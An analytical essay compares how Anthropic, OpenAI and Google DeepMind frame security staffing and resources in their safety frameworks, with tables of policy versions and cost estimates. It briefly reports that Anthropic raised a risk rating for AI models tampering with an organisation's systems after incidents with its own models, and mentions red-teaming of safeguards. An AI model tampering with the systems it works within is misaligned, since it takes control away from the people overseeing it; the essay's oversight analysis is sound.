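A standard is most useful when the company sets the test in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for doing so. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said a report would compare the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic also assessed its own work here, and the goal concerned misuse rather than theft. But because the company had named the comparison beforehand, outsiders can ask for the results and argue about whether the comparison was fair, which would be harder if it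 had only promised to "improve our testing".

A stated position can be useful in the same way even if the company sets no target. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for one category of risk, which includes AI models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low" after incidents involving its own models. Anthropic chose both ratings, but readers could still see that it had become less confident, which they could not have done if it hadn't published the earlier rating.

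This use of a standard depends on old versions staying available and on wording precise enough to show when a company has fallen short. Anthropic has promised to keep past Roadmaps online. GovAI thinks the Roadmap's concrete near-term goals make it easier to judge how realistic the company's plans are and how much progress it is making. A "strong argument" is a much worse test, because two people can read the same argument and disagree about whether it is strong.

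Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's commitments are now only statements of intent, but he has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period even though doing so seriously harms it. An earlier test of Anthropic's security resourcing will come from one of the Roadmap goals he lists, which is to improve security across the board by 1 July 2027. If Anthropic misses that date, outsiders will have good reason to ask whether it assigned enough people to the work, though a technical problem or a change of plan could also explain the delay.

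## What Anthropic's policy has said about security staff

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's policy included an estimate that 5 to 10% of its employees would have to work on security. Anthropic left the estimate out of version 3.0, and the main related provision that remains is one officer's duty to ensure that resources are sufficient.

| Version | In force from | Share of staff | Other wording on resources |
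|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | None | "funding for substantial capacity"; a dedicated team to attack the company's own systems |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Roughly 5–10% | "sufficient resources in security"; an officer oversees their allocation |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Roughly 5–10% | As in 2.0 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Roughly 5–10% | As in 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | None | The officer's duty; a plan to "resource and complete" security research projects |
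| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | None | As in 3.0 |

### From "substantial capacity" to a percentage

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic grouped its ASL-3 security measures into a few themes, based on the then-unpublished RAND report on model weights. Under one theme, about people and money, Anthropic wrote that break-in tests, varied security experience, experience of real incidents and "funding for substantial capacity" all "should contribute". It was firmer about a "dedicated, resourced security red team", meaning staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses before others do. This team "must" support testing for insider threats, with continuing access to designs and code.

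Anthropic put no number on any of this, although it quantified effort elsewhere in the same document. It budgeted roughly $1,000 for each attempt at a task when testing whether a model could act on its own. It also expected experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" per topic trying to misuse a model before its release. A number for security would have been harder to choose because, unlike a model test, a security programme has no end date and grows with the company.

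In version 1.0, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training, and to use the pause to build whatever security was missing. In version 2.1, Anthropic still promised to have internal procedures for a pause, but its governance commitments no longer mentioned finances.

The percentage first appeared in version 2.0. Under the heading "Resourcing", Anthropic committed to investing sufficient resources in security, and expected this to require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work". Versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept the sentence unchanged. The standard no longer included the in-house red team, and Anthropic now expected periodic tests by independent, well-known experts.

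According to the changelog, Anthropic made its safeguards less prescriptive in version 2.0, replacing detailed measures with the results they should achieve. It is slightly odd that the same version added a figure for security's share of staff, which is an input rather than a result.

Anthropic didn't explain in the policy how it arrived at the range. It may have estimated how many people it would need for the 17 planned security controls it published the same day. It may have borrowed from a RAND report, which had suggested 5% of headcount for SL3 earlier that year and which Anthropic cites in the next item. Or the range may have roughly described the security staff it already had. The last possibility matters because a company that already has 7% of its staff in security can promise 5 to 10% without hiring anyone, while a company at 2% would have to more than double its team.

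### What the sentence committed Anthropic to

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed the "Resourcing" item among the criteria the company would "need to satisfy" to show that it met the ASL-3 Security Standard. The item required Anthropic to invest "sufficient" resources, and the percentage was its forecast of what that would take. If 3% of its staff had worked in security, Anthropic could have argued that 3% had turned out to be enough, without breaking its commitment.

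Most of the concrete detail in the standard, not just the detail on staffing, used this weak wording. Anthropic "expected" its access controls to include encryption and physical security, and its monitoring to include decoys for intruders. In version 1.0, Anthropic had said it would "commit to" its security themes. The later versions were more precise about staff but less binding, and a reader could easily have missed the difference. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky concedes that it had been easy to think of the policy as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast".

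The sentence is also hard to test, mostly because the item doesn't define "security-adjacent". A company with 1,000 employees might have 30 security engineers, or 3%, which is well below the range. But it might also have 20 people who run its cloud systems, 15 who manage staff laptops, 10 who guard the offices and 5 who buy hardware. If it counts them as security-adjacent, the total is 80 people, or 8%, which is within the range.

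The broad count can be honest, because the ASL-3 Security Standard covered cloud security, software updates on staff machines, physical security and hardware purchasing, all of which require staff. But the company has the same 80 people whichever count it uses, and an outsider who heard "8%" would probably imagine something closer to 80 security engineers.

The word "dedicated" raises a similar problem. Suppose 200 software engineers each spend one day a week on security. Together they do the work of 40 full-time people, which would be another 4% at a company of 1,000. On a strict reading, none of them counts, because none works only on security. The strict reading seems more natural, but it would penalise a company that made security part of every engineer's job, which many security specialists would consider good practice.

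The share can also change for reasons unrelated to security. If a company with 70 security staff out of 1,000 employees (7%) hires 20 more security staff and 980 salespeople and researchers, its share falls to 90 out of 2,000 (4.5%), which is below the range even though its security team has grown. The drop may still matter, because the company may have more laptops and accounts to protect. Outside contractors don't count as employees, so a company that pays another firm to watch its systems at night will have a lower share than one that hires its own night staff.

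The range had no calendar date either. Anthropic tied it to meeting the ASL-3 standard, which it tied in turn to what its models could do. In versions 2.0 to 2.2, it aimed to meet the standard, or be close to meeting it, by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This set a deadline for the standard as a whole, but nobody outside the company could have said in October 2024 which month it would fall in, or how far along the hiring should have been by then.

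Anthropic also did not have to publish the share it reached. Version 2.2 required it to write a Safeguards Report documenting how it had implemented the standard and arguing that it had met it. Because "Resourcing" was part of the standard, the report should have covered resources in some form. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then, with their decision, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised the public only summaries of these reports, released when it deployed a model and without the sensitive details.

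The range still had some value. If a former employee had revealed that only 1% of Anthropic's staff worked on security, even on a generous count, the company would have had to explain why its own estimate was at least five times too high. Critics would have had much less basis for a challenge if Anthropic had promised only "sufficient resources."

### What the range means in people and money

Anthropic's policy doesn't give the company's total headcount, so the sizes below are illustrations. The cost column again assumes $500,000 a year per person.

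| Employees | Security staff at 5% | Security staff at 10% | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 | $25–50 million |
| 3,000 | 150 | 300 | $75–150 million |
| 5,000 | 250 | 500 | $125–250 million |

The calculation is simply:

yearly cost = employees × share in security × cost per person

At 5,000 employees and 5%, for example, it gives 5,000 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $125 million.

At a company of 1,000, the range implies between four and nine times the bare minimum of 11.5 people needed to run Anthropic's October 2024 list. If Anthropic meant the range seriously, it was planning for a substantial security department. The range is the best support in the policy for the view that a demanding standard implies heavy spending.

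The cost estimate is much less certain than the headcount. The headcount range includes both office guards and people who manage laptops, who generally cost far less, and specialists who can find unknown software flaws. If the average cost per person is between $300,000 and $800,000, a company of 5,000 could spend anywhere from $75 million (250 people at $300,000 each) to $400 million (500 people at $800,000 each). The high estimate is more than five times the low one, even if the company's size is known exactly and the headcount range is right.

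The average cost also depends on which staff are counted. In the example of the 1,000-person company, suppose the 30 security engineers cost $700,000 each and the 50 adjacent staff cost $250,000 each. The total is $33.5 million, with $21 million for the engineers and $12.5 million for the others. Multiplying all 80 people by $500,000 gives $40 million. The broader a company's definition of "security-adjacent", the more an outsider is likely to overestimate what a given percentage of staff costs.

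These figures leave out software, equipment, outside testers and the computing power used for monitoring. They are also a poor guide to security's share of the company's overall spending. If security staff cost about as much as other employees, 5 to 10% of staff is also 5 to 10% of payroll. But AI developers spend heavily on computing power. If payroll were a fifth of all spending, security staff would account for only 1 to 2% of the total.

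A target set as a share of employees has the advantage of rising as the company grows. A company that doubles from 1,000 employees to 2,000 has to add 50 security staff to stay at 5%, whereas a fixed target of 50 wouldn't require it to add any. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic wanted some of its controls to "scale as an organization scales", and a percentage target applies the same idea to staffing.

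But a rising target can be hard to meet quickly. Suppose the 1,000-person company starts with 20 security staff and wants to reach 5% while it doubles in size within a year. It would need 100 security staff, so it would have to hire 80 in twelve months, four times its original team. The existing 20 would have to interview and train all of them while protecting the company. This is one reason a company that can afford a security team might still lack one.

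Anthropic never adjusted the 5 to 10% range when the security work changed. In May 2025 it narrowed the set of insiders that the ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop, which should have reduced the work at least a little. The range may have been wide enough to absorb the change, but it looks more like a rule of thumb than the result of a detailed staffing plan, which would have had to change with the set of attackers it covered.

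### What activating ASL-3 implies about the share

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, the same month version 2.2 of its policy took effect. Under that version, Anthropic could treat the standard as met once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were satisfied with the Safeguards Report. Activation therefore implies that they considered the resources sufficient. They could have reached that judgment with 4% or 12% of staff in security, so activation doesn't show that the share was between 5 and 10%.

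The count of more than 100 security controls doesn't show how many security staff there are either, since a company could run them with 30 badly overstretched people or with 300.

Versions 2.0 to 2.2 would also have made Anthropic review resources a second time, because they required it to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. A re-approval would have been a natural time to ask whether the security team had kept pace with the company's growth. The first was due by about May 2026, a year after activation, but Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. The new policy is stricter about timing, since it requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, but it no longer includes a staffing range that Anthropic could compare its team against.

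### How the figure disappeared

Version 3.0 doesn't say what share of Anthropic's staff should work on security. Anthropic removed the sentence that gave a figure along with the rest of its description of the ASL-3 Security Standard. The changelog entry only calls the new version "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a separate post for the reasoning. In the four updates up to version 3.4, Anthropic changed capability thresholds, reporting rules and the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but didn't bring back a staffing figure.

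In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic comes closest to giving a reason. It writes that it has found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for the protections future models will need, so it now asks for a "strong argument" instead.

This isn't a very convincing reason for dropping the staff range. The range was approximate, spanned a factor of two and was only an expectation, so it was less rigid than a required control, which a company may have to keep running after better methods appear. If Anthropic had found that it needed 3% or 15%, it could have written that and explained why. The appendix is also about future levels of capability, whereas the range concerned protections that Anthropic had already activated and promised to keep.

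GovAI defends the rewrite more generally, arguing that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. This is a good argument for removing a promise that has become too expensive. It is weaker here because the staffing sentence was a claim that could turn out to be wrong, not a promise Anthropic could break. Admitting such an error would have been useful to other companies planning the same protections.

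A better argument for dropping the number, which Anthropic doesn't make in the policy, is that AI systems may take over a growing part of security work, such as the log analysis that Anthropic plans to automate. A team that works this way might do more with 3% of staff than it once did with 8%, and a fixed range could then push the company to hire people it didn't need. But this would justify publishing a new figure with an explanation, or adding a figure for computing power, rather than giving no figure at all.

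The sentence probably disappeared because it belonged to a standard that Anthropic was deleting and nobody thought it important enough to move elsewhere. If so, the removal is poor evidence that Anthropic planned to cut its security staff. It does suggest that the company cared little whether outsiders could check the number.

Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but the wording probably doesn't commit it to the old staffing level. The current policy's examples of these protections are filters on dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, tests, bug bounties and "a number of noteworthy security controls", but not staff. Anthropic also allows that "specifics may change", provided the measures stay at least as robust. Under that condition, it could halve the security team and still keep this promise.

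The old range is still evidence of what Anthropic believed. For sixteen months, its considered view was that stopping most non-state attackers would take roughly 5–10% of employees. It now says it maintains protections at least that strong, on models that are presumably more attractive to thieves. If security staff later turned out to be 2% of its employees, outsiders could fairly expect Anthropic to explain what had changed. Better automation might be a good explanation.

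### The officer's duty to oversee resources

Only one explicit duty concerning resources survived the rewrite, and it belongs to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy. The officer had no such duty in version 1.0, but Anthropic required a quarterly report on implementation to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, "explicitly noting any deficiencies". In version 2.0, Anthropic made the officer responsible for overseeing implementation, "including the allocation of sufficient resources", and it has kept those words through version 3.4.

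"Sufficient" had a clearer meaning in 2024 than it has now, because the policy the officer was responsible for implementing included the ASL-3 Security Standard, which gave a staffing range. An officer who found 2% of staff working on security could point to that range and ask the chief executive for more people. The officer can still ask, but no longer has a published company figure to cite, which makes it harder to compete for budget with teams that bring in revenue.

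The policy makes the officer responsible for overseeing resource allocation but gives the officer no security budget and no right to move staff between teams. The officer does have some leverage, since Anthropic needs the officer's approval for each Risk Report. An officer who thought the security team was too small could refuse to approve a report, but that would be a drastic and clumsy way to get a few more engineers.

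The officer responsible for seeing that resources are sufficient also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and so has a large say in what "sufficient" means. An employee who thinks the security team is dangerously small can report it as possible non-compliance, to the officer or to someone else, but whoever investigates will have to decide whether the policy required a bigger team. The employee could at least have cited the range under version 2.2, but under version 3.4 the complaint would probably be one person's opinion of what is enough against another's.

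The old quarterly report might have handled understaffing better. An officer who has to list deficiencies every three months can report, for example, 15 unfilled security posts without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. The current policy also has a quarterly update to the board, but it covers reports of potential non-compliance, so it needn't mention understaffing that nobody has reported. The officer may well tell the board anyway, and the board can always ask.

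In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic says it publishes its Frontier Safety Roadmap partly because safety work can be hard to "appropriately prioritize and resource" and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. This makes it more plausible that a security team would sometimes lose a dispute over staff. A published staffing number would help the team in such a dispute.

### What Risk Reports have to cover

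Risk Reports are now the main place where Anthropic has to describe its security to the public. For each model a report covers, Anthropic must describe the protections it has, including those for security, and discuss how effective they are. It must also mention noteworthy changes since the last report and any Roadmap goals it has missed. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to report how many people run the protections, what they cost or how many security jobs are vacant.

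Anthropic can include these things voluntarily. The requirement to discuss effectiveness gives it a reason to, because a control that depends on people works only if enough of them are available. For example, a report might describe how staff review alerts about unusual access to model weights. If three people handle 2,000 alerts a week, the control does little in practice, and Anthropic would have to disclose that to give a candid account of its effectiveness. But a company could also describe the alert system accurately without mentioning how many people review the alerts.

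The rule on changes works similarly. If Anthropic moved half of its log reviewers to another project and started reviewing logs weekly instead of daily, it would have to report that change in practice if it considered it noteworthy. If the remaining reviewers kept up the daily schedule by working late and skimming, the practice would look the same on paper, and readers would learn about the staffing cut only once it had visibly weakened a control.

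Anthropic can also redact material from the public version, for example if somebody could exploit the information to cause harm. That could plausibly cover details of a security team. Since July 2026 the company has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. So if Anthropic redacted a headcount, readers should be able to see that something was missing, although perhaps not what.

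A company-wide percentage for security staff reveals very little that would help attackers, though the worry is reasonable for some details, such as how many people watch the systems on Sunday nights. Anthropic published an expected range for sixteen months, so it evidently didn't regard the approximate size of its security team as too dangerous to discuss. Attackers would learn only slightly more from the actual share than from the forecast, while it would be far more informative to everyone else.

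If even that seemed too risky, Anthropic could have an outside auditor check the number. A commenter on *Anthropic Reflections on Our Responsible Scaling Policy* suggested a similar compromise for internal policies that a company doesn't want to publish, in which an auditor reads the document and publishes an opinion of it. For staffing, the auditor could confirm that between 5 and 10% of employees worked on security and state which jobs it had counted, while keeping the exact figure and the rota private. A staffing figure would be one of the easier parts of a Risk Report to verify.

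## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise without staffing figures

Anthropic once estimated how many security staff it would need. OpenAI and Google DeepMind give no such estimate in their current frameworks, so outsiders have to infer staffing needs from the protections they promise. OpenAI lists security practices but says little about which attackers they should stop, while Google DeepMind says more about the attackers and less about the practices.

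### OpenAI's controls for High capability

OpenAI applies one security standard to every model that crosses a High threshold, whether for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. The controls must be in place while the company develops the model, so it can't leave them until release. An appendix sets out 16 practices in six groups:

| Group (number of practices) | What it would need | Quantity in the text |
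|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling and risk management (3) | Analysts who work out how attackers might get in; outside assessors | None |
| Layered defences (2) | Engineers for networks, encryption and data centres; login hardware | None |
| Access management (2) | Managed laptops; login software; people who review who can reach what | More than one proof of identity at login |
| Secure development and supply chain (3) | Code-scanning tools; reviewers; staff who vet suppliers | More than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure |
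| Operations (3) | Log-analysis software; people on call; engineers who fix flaws; specialists who simulate attacks | "24x7 on-call staff" |
| Auditing and transparency (3) | Outside auditors; staff who gather evidence and write public summaries | None |

OpenAI fixes only three quantities here, and two of them amount to "more than one". A company could keep the promise of staff on call at all hours at little cost. Suppose six engineers take turns being on call for a week and otherwise do their ordinary jobs. If alerts take up a fifth of the on-call engineer's working week, the arrangement uses 0.2 of a full-time person, or $100,000 a year at the $500,000 per person assumed earlier. Having someone watch the monitoring screens at all hours takes 5.25 people and costs about $2.6 million a year. "On call" fits the cheaper arrangement better, although OpenAI may well do more.

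OpenAI also uses the word "regularly" four times in its security list without giving an interval. One use refers to audits of who has access to what. At a hypothetical company with 3,000 employees and ten permissions per employee, a full audit takes 500 hours if each permission takes a minute to review. If each reviewer works 32 hours a week after leave and training, a yearly audit requires about 0.3 of a reviewer and a monthly audit requires 3.6, and either schedule would count as regular.

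OpenAI requires employees to log in from company-managed devices with more than one proof of identity. Access to highly capable models "must be strictly limited" but only "may require additional approvals", so OpenAI could meet this standard without requiring two people to approve access to the weights.

There is also some doubt about how binding the list is. OpenAI introduces the security practices with the words "We will require", but describes the contents of the whole appendix as illustrative. The list reads more naturally as a set of requirements, because OpenAI's main text treats these practices as the High standard.

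OpenAI comes closest to discussing the scale of spending when it explains its self-improvement thresholds. It expects to need "large-scale safety research, operations, and security investments" by the time a model can fully automate AI research. It wants to have made significant progress on these at the High threshold, when a model is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This is decent evidence that OpenAI expects security to become expensive, but "large-scale" also covers research and operations, so it's unclear how much of the money would go to security.

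The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal panel, can recommend investments that it thinks upcoming models will need. These might well include staff numbers or a budget. OpenAI promises to document the panel's recommendations internally but does not promise to publish any figures in them.

### How the list grew out of the 2023 beta

OpenAI's earlier security standard, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), was much shorter. The company promised to harden its security by the time a model reached "high" risk, measured before any safeguards. It defined hardening as setting up controls against theft "as assessed and implemented by the Security team", which left the team to judge its own work.

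The steps that this "might require" in the beta included restricting access to a short list of named people, running the model only in tightly controlled environments, and giving information security controls a higher priority. A higher priority could mean more money, or it could mean that the same engineers work on security before other tasks.

Version 2 is clearly an improvement for anyone who wants to know what OpenAI does. Sixteen required practices replace three possible ones, and OpenAI now wants outside auditors to validate its security controls. (The beta also promised independent audits, but they covered the risk evaluations and "corresponding mitigations", with no separate mention of security.)

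The beta was slightly more informative about attackers. In an example scenario about a dangerously persuasive model, OpenAI writes that it would have to prevent theft by "relevant actors", which would probably include foreign disinformation groups. An outsider could have made a rough estimate based on what it takes to stop such a group. Version 2 refers only to "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from an amateur hacker to a foreign intelligence service.

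OpenAI also acknowledged in the beta that hardening security takes time, and planned an internal roadmap so that it could start early. In version 2 it promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Neither version gives the lead time in months. This omission is important for staffing because a company that starts recruiting specialists three months before it needs them will probably not have them in time.

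### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document it issued in May 2026, covers some of the same topics. It mostly describes what OpenAI does now, whereas the Preparedness Framework sets out what OpenAI will require. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is therefore slightly better evidence of present spending.

OpenAI is firmer on access to model weights, for example. It writes that it protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as "multi-party approval". It also limits how fast authorised staff can draw on the weights through internal interfaces, restricts outgoing connections by default, and screens both employees and contractors. All of this requires engineering and some recurring work, but OpenAI gives no figures, such as how many people can approve a request or how low the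 limits are.

The document's only statement about security resources is that OpenAI's security programme "applies a risk-based approach to allocate resources effectively", meaning that OpenAI puts more resources where it thinks the risk is greater. This could be true whatever the size of its security staff.

OpenAI also claims "27/7/365" incident response, evidently a typo for 24/7. This is the closest the document comes to giving a staffing figure.

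The outside checks OpenAI lists are ISO 27001 certification, simulated attacks and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. These are better evidence of a real security programme than OpenAI's word alone, but OpenAI reports no staff or budget figures from them here.

The section on responsibility is mostly about legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code of practice. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't name an officer who must make sure the security team is large enough. The document mentions the chief information security officer only as one of several people who may propose changes to it. OpenAI refers readers who want more detail on decisions about releasing models to the part of the Preparedness Framework that makes the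 chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, responsible for resourcing.

OpenAI will also assess at least once a year whether the Frontier Governance Framework is still adequate and, for the European code, whether the company has failed to follow it. If OpenAI finds such a failure, it must draw up and carry out a plan to fix it. The plan might mention an understaffed team, but only if understaffing had already caused such a failure.

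European regulators may see more than the public does. For the purposes of the European code, OpenAI describes the published document as a summary of its safety and security framework, so the full version could contain resource details that the summary leaves out.

### Whether the High standard is too vague

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, called OpenAI's High security standard "super vague", and he has a good case. For example, OpenAI promises to "embrace Zero Trust principles", which means designing systems that check every request, even one from inside the company's own network. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same company had embraced those principles.

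In the same appendix, OpenAI is more precise about safeguards against misuse by customers. It lists possible measures of success, such as how long it takes to fix a newly discovered way around the model's refusals, or how well human monitoring teams meet their response targets. The security list has no such measures. This is odd, because OpenAI says it selects security controls by a similar method, in which it decides how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. If the company follows that method, it should already have internal targets for its security controls.

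An outsider could learn quite a lot about staffing from a published target. A company that promised to fix every serious software flaw within 48 hours, including at weekends, would need engineers on duty or on call for every important system. OpenAI's promise, which is roughly "consistent patching", doesn't imply such staffing.

The best argument against publishing more detail is that it would help attackers and go out of date quickly. Knowing which monitoring software OpenAI runs, for example, would be useful to a thief. A list of specific tools written in April 2025 could easily be wrong by now, and the company would then have to choose between keeping its promise and running better security. Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning its own list of controls. OpenAI presumably agrees, since it reserves the right to redact what it publishes about safeguards to protect safety or intellectual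 property.

The reply is convincing for technical details but much less so for the other things OpenAI leaves out. Attackers gain very little from learning that a company audits access every quarter, or that it wants to withstand criminal syndicates. Such statements also go out of date slowly, because criminal syndicates were a threat in 2023 and still are, even if the best defences have changed. Google DeepMind evidently sees little danger in such disclosures, since it says which attackers its level 2+ is meant to address.

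Stein-Perlman's description of the standard as "super vague" is about right as far as spending is concerned, but it goes too far for a few items. Anyone inside OpenAI can see whether employees use managed devices. OpenAI also promises to publish summaries of security findings, fixes and "key metrics", so outsiders can check whether those summaries appear.

### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind has five capability thresholds that it associates with severe harm, and recommends a security level for each:

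| When a model... | Recommended level | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gives people with low to medium resources significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 2+ | Those who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal as well as a criminal syndicate |
| Gives significant help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but defenders can adapt after a theft |
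| Can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | 2+ | Harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Has substantially accelerated AI development | 3 | A thief could use it to build more powerful models |
| Can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 | A thief could reach far more dangerous capabilities in a short time |

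The company also has two lower thresholds for "significant" harm. It gives no specific security level for either.

Google DeepMind weighs security against "innovation costs" or "costs to innovation" for every threshold except the one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. For example, it thinks well-resourced states might be interested in models that could help with cyberattacks, but that stronger protection is probably not worth the cost. This supports the argument that demanding standards are expensive, since cheap security would not require such a trade-off. But the cost it means may be mostly slower research, which wouldn't show up in a security budget.

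Most of the recommendations are for the new level 2+, which adds measures to SL2 against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. SL3 is meant to stop much the same people, but Google DeepMind doesn't promise that level 2+ will stop them, and doesn't explain how far short of SL3 it falls.

By RAND's staffing estimates, a company of 3,000 could outsource its round-the-clock team at SL2 but would need 150 security staff at SL3. Level 2+ could require staffing almost anywhere between the two.

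Google DeepMind gives examples of what level 2+ "may include", including background checks for people with sensitive access, reviews of training data for signs of tampering, and simulated attacks by well-resourced groups. It describes levels 3 and 4 even more briefly. At level 3 it might add measures that stop anyone from accessing the weights on their own, and at level 4 it might isolate the weights and strengthen its data centres. It doesn't give a size or frequency for any of these examples.

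According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, earlier versions recommended only SL2 for the misuse thresholds, so the company raised its standard in April 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean that it hired anyone, because Google may have had an insider-risk team for years and updated the text to match what it already did.

### What a level tells an outsider that a list doesn't

A company could follow all 16 of OpenAI's practices and still lose a model's weights if a criminal group bribed an engineer with authorized access, because each practice can be in place but too weak. A company that claimed to be at security level 3 would be claiming that it can defend against this attack. A security level also covers attack routes that nobody thought to list, and it lets outsiders compare companies that use the same scale.

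A list of security measures is easier to check than a security level. An auditor can ask to see the access logs, the patching records and the contract with the specialists who simulate attacks. If the company says only that it is at level 3, the auditor has to work out what to look for, and may not learn whether the claim is true until someone attempts a theft.

For someone estimating a security budget, a list suggests which jobs need doing but not how much effort each takes. They can estimate a total from a security level, but only if an independent body such as RAND has estimated what the level takes and the company accepts that estimate. Google DeepMind leaves out RAND's benchmarks, so an outsider who multiplies its headcount by 5% is relying on a figure the company has never endorsed.

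### Which level Google DeepMind meets now

Google DeepMind doesn't say in its framework which security level it has reached. It presents the levels as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI" should apply, and adds that its overall security "may commonly exceed" them. Google DeepMind (2025) was a little more cautious when it introduced the recommendations, writing that "some aspects" of its security might exceed them. A company at level 2 and a company at level 4 could both use the newer wording.

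The obvious place to look for a statement of the current level is the model reports. Google DeepMind publishes these for its most capable models, and they include the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and the newest, the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The headings in the newest report's chapter on "Safety and Security Mitigations" are mostly about how the model behaves and who may use it. They cover training, safeguards while the model is running, account monitoring, control of the AI itself and a trusted-access programme. None mentions the theft of model weights, which suggests that weight security is not a prominent subject of the chapter, though the text under the headings may still discuss it.

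The headings do help show which level the framework would call for today. One reads "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which suggests Google DeepMind doesn't think Argon has reached the threshold for level 3. Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the company's summary "cannot rule out various thresholds". If Google DeepMind treats any of the three misuse thresholds as reached, the recommended level is 2+, which has the least detail about staffing.

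Even then, an outsider couldn't conclude that Argon's weights have level 2+ protection, because the company can accept weaker security than it recommends. The company could resolve this with one sentence in each model report stating which level applied to the weights and the basis for that claim.

### Security costs shared with a parent company

Google DeepMind protects its models with "Google's common security infrastructure", which it shares with the rest of the company. The current framework refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind", a change noted in the commentary on version 3.1. Sharing infrastructure probably makes the models safer, since a laboratory can use specialists and tools it could hardly justify paying for alone. It also makes it very hard to tell how much Google DeepMind spends on security.

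To see why, imagine a parent company with 150,000 employees and 2,000 security staff who cost $1 billion a year. Its AI laboratory has 5,000 employees and uses a fifth of the company's computing power. At least four methods of working out the laboratory's share are reasonable:

| Method (all figures invented) | Laboratory's security cost |
|---|---|
| What the parent would save if the laboratory closed | $20 million |
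| Share of employees (5,000 of 150,000) | $33 million |
| Share of computing power (one fifth) | $200 million |
| What the laboratory would pay to protect itself alone | $300 million |

The highest answer is fifteen times the lowest, though nobody has lied or hidden anything. Closing the laboratory would save little because the parent would still have to guard its own data centres and keep its own laptops up to date, while running the laboratory independently would cost a lot because it would have to build all of that from scratch.

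The extra cost of the measures the company added because of its AI safety framework, which might be close to the $20 million, is the most useful figure for an outsider judging whether the framework has led the company to spend more. The $20 million is far too low for judging whether a thief would face serious opposition, because the shared defences matter too.

Percentages of staff have the same problem. RAND's 5% would mean 250 people at Google DeepMind but 7,500 across its parent company. The lower figure leaves out the shared team that does much of the security work, and the higher one includes thousands of people who may mainly protect email accounts, advertising systems and office buildings.

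Outsiders could learn Google DeepMind's security spending from the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent, only if those accounts separated security from other costs and then split it between Google DeepMind and the rest of the group. Even a precise total for Google's security spending would leave outsiders to guess Google DeepMind's share, and the company could change that share considerably by choosing a different way to divide the total.

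OpenAI has no parent company as large as Google DeepMind's, so a security headcount would be easier to interpret there. The count would still be incomplete, because a company that rents computing power pays for guards and locked server rooms as part of the rent, and those costs don't show up in its security headcount.

### How far each text narrows the range of spending

OpenAI's list implies a rough minimum of 6.5 security staff for a company of 3,000 employees. This assumes that an outside firm handles the audits and that each of the other five groups of practices needs one person at work during office hours. Each post takes 1.25 people with leave and training, so the five take 6.25, and the low-staffing on-call arrangement brings the total to about 6.5. The list is equally consistent with the company having 10% of its staff, or 300 people, in security. That is about 46 times the minimum,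 and the list doesn't rule out a higher number.

Google DeepMind's level 2+ gives a slightly better idea of the maximum staffing. It is presumably less demanding than SL3, so RAND's figure of 150 people is a plausible upper reference point for a company of the same size. The minimum is weaker than OpenAI's, because RAND lets a company outsource its security team at SL2 and Google DeepMind only says what the extra measures "may include".

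OpenAI's text is more useful than Google DeepMind's for estimating present spending, because it requires particular practices and OpenAI claims in the Frontier Governance Framework to run many of them already. Google DeepMind's text would become more useful if a model reached the threshold for level 3 and the company said its security had reached that level too, since RAND has estimated the staff needed for it. Neither text supports an estimate nearly as precise as Anthropic's old range of 5 to 10% of employees, despite that range's faults.

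## Whether the commitments hold when they become costly

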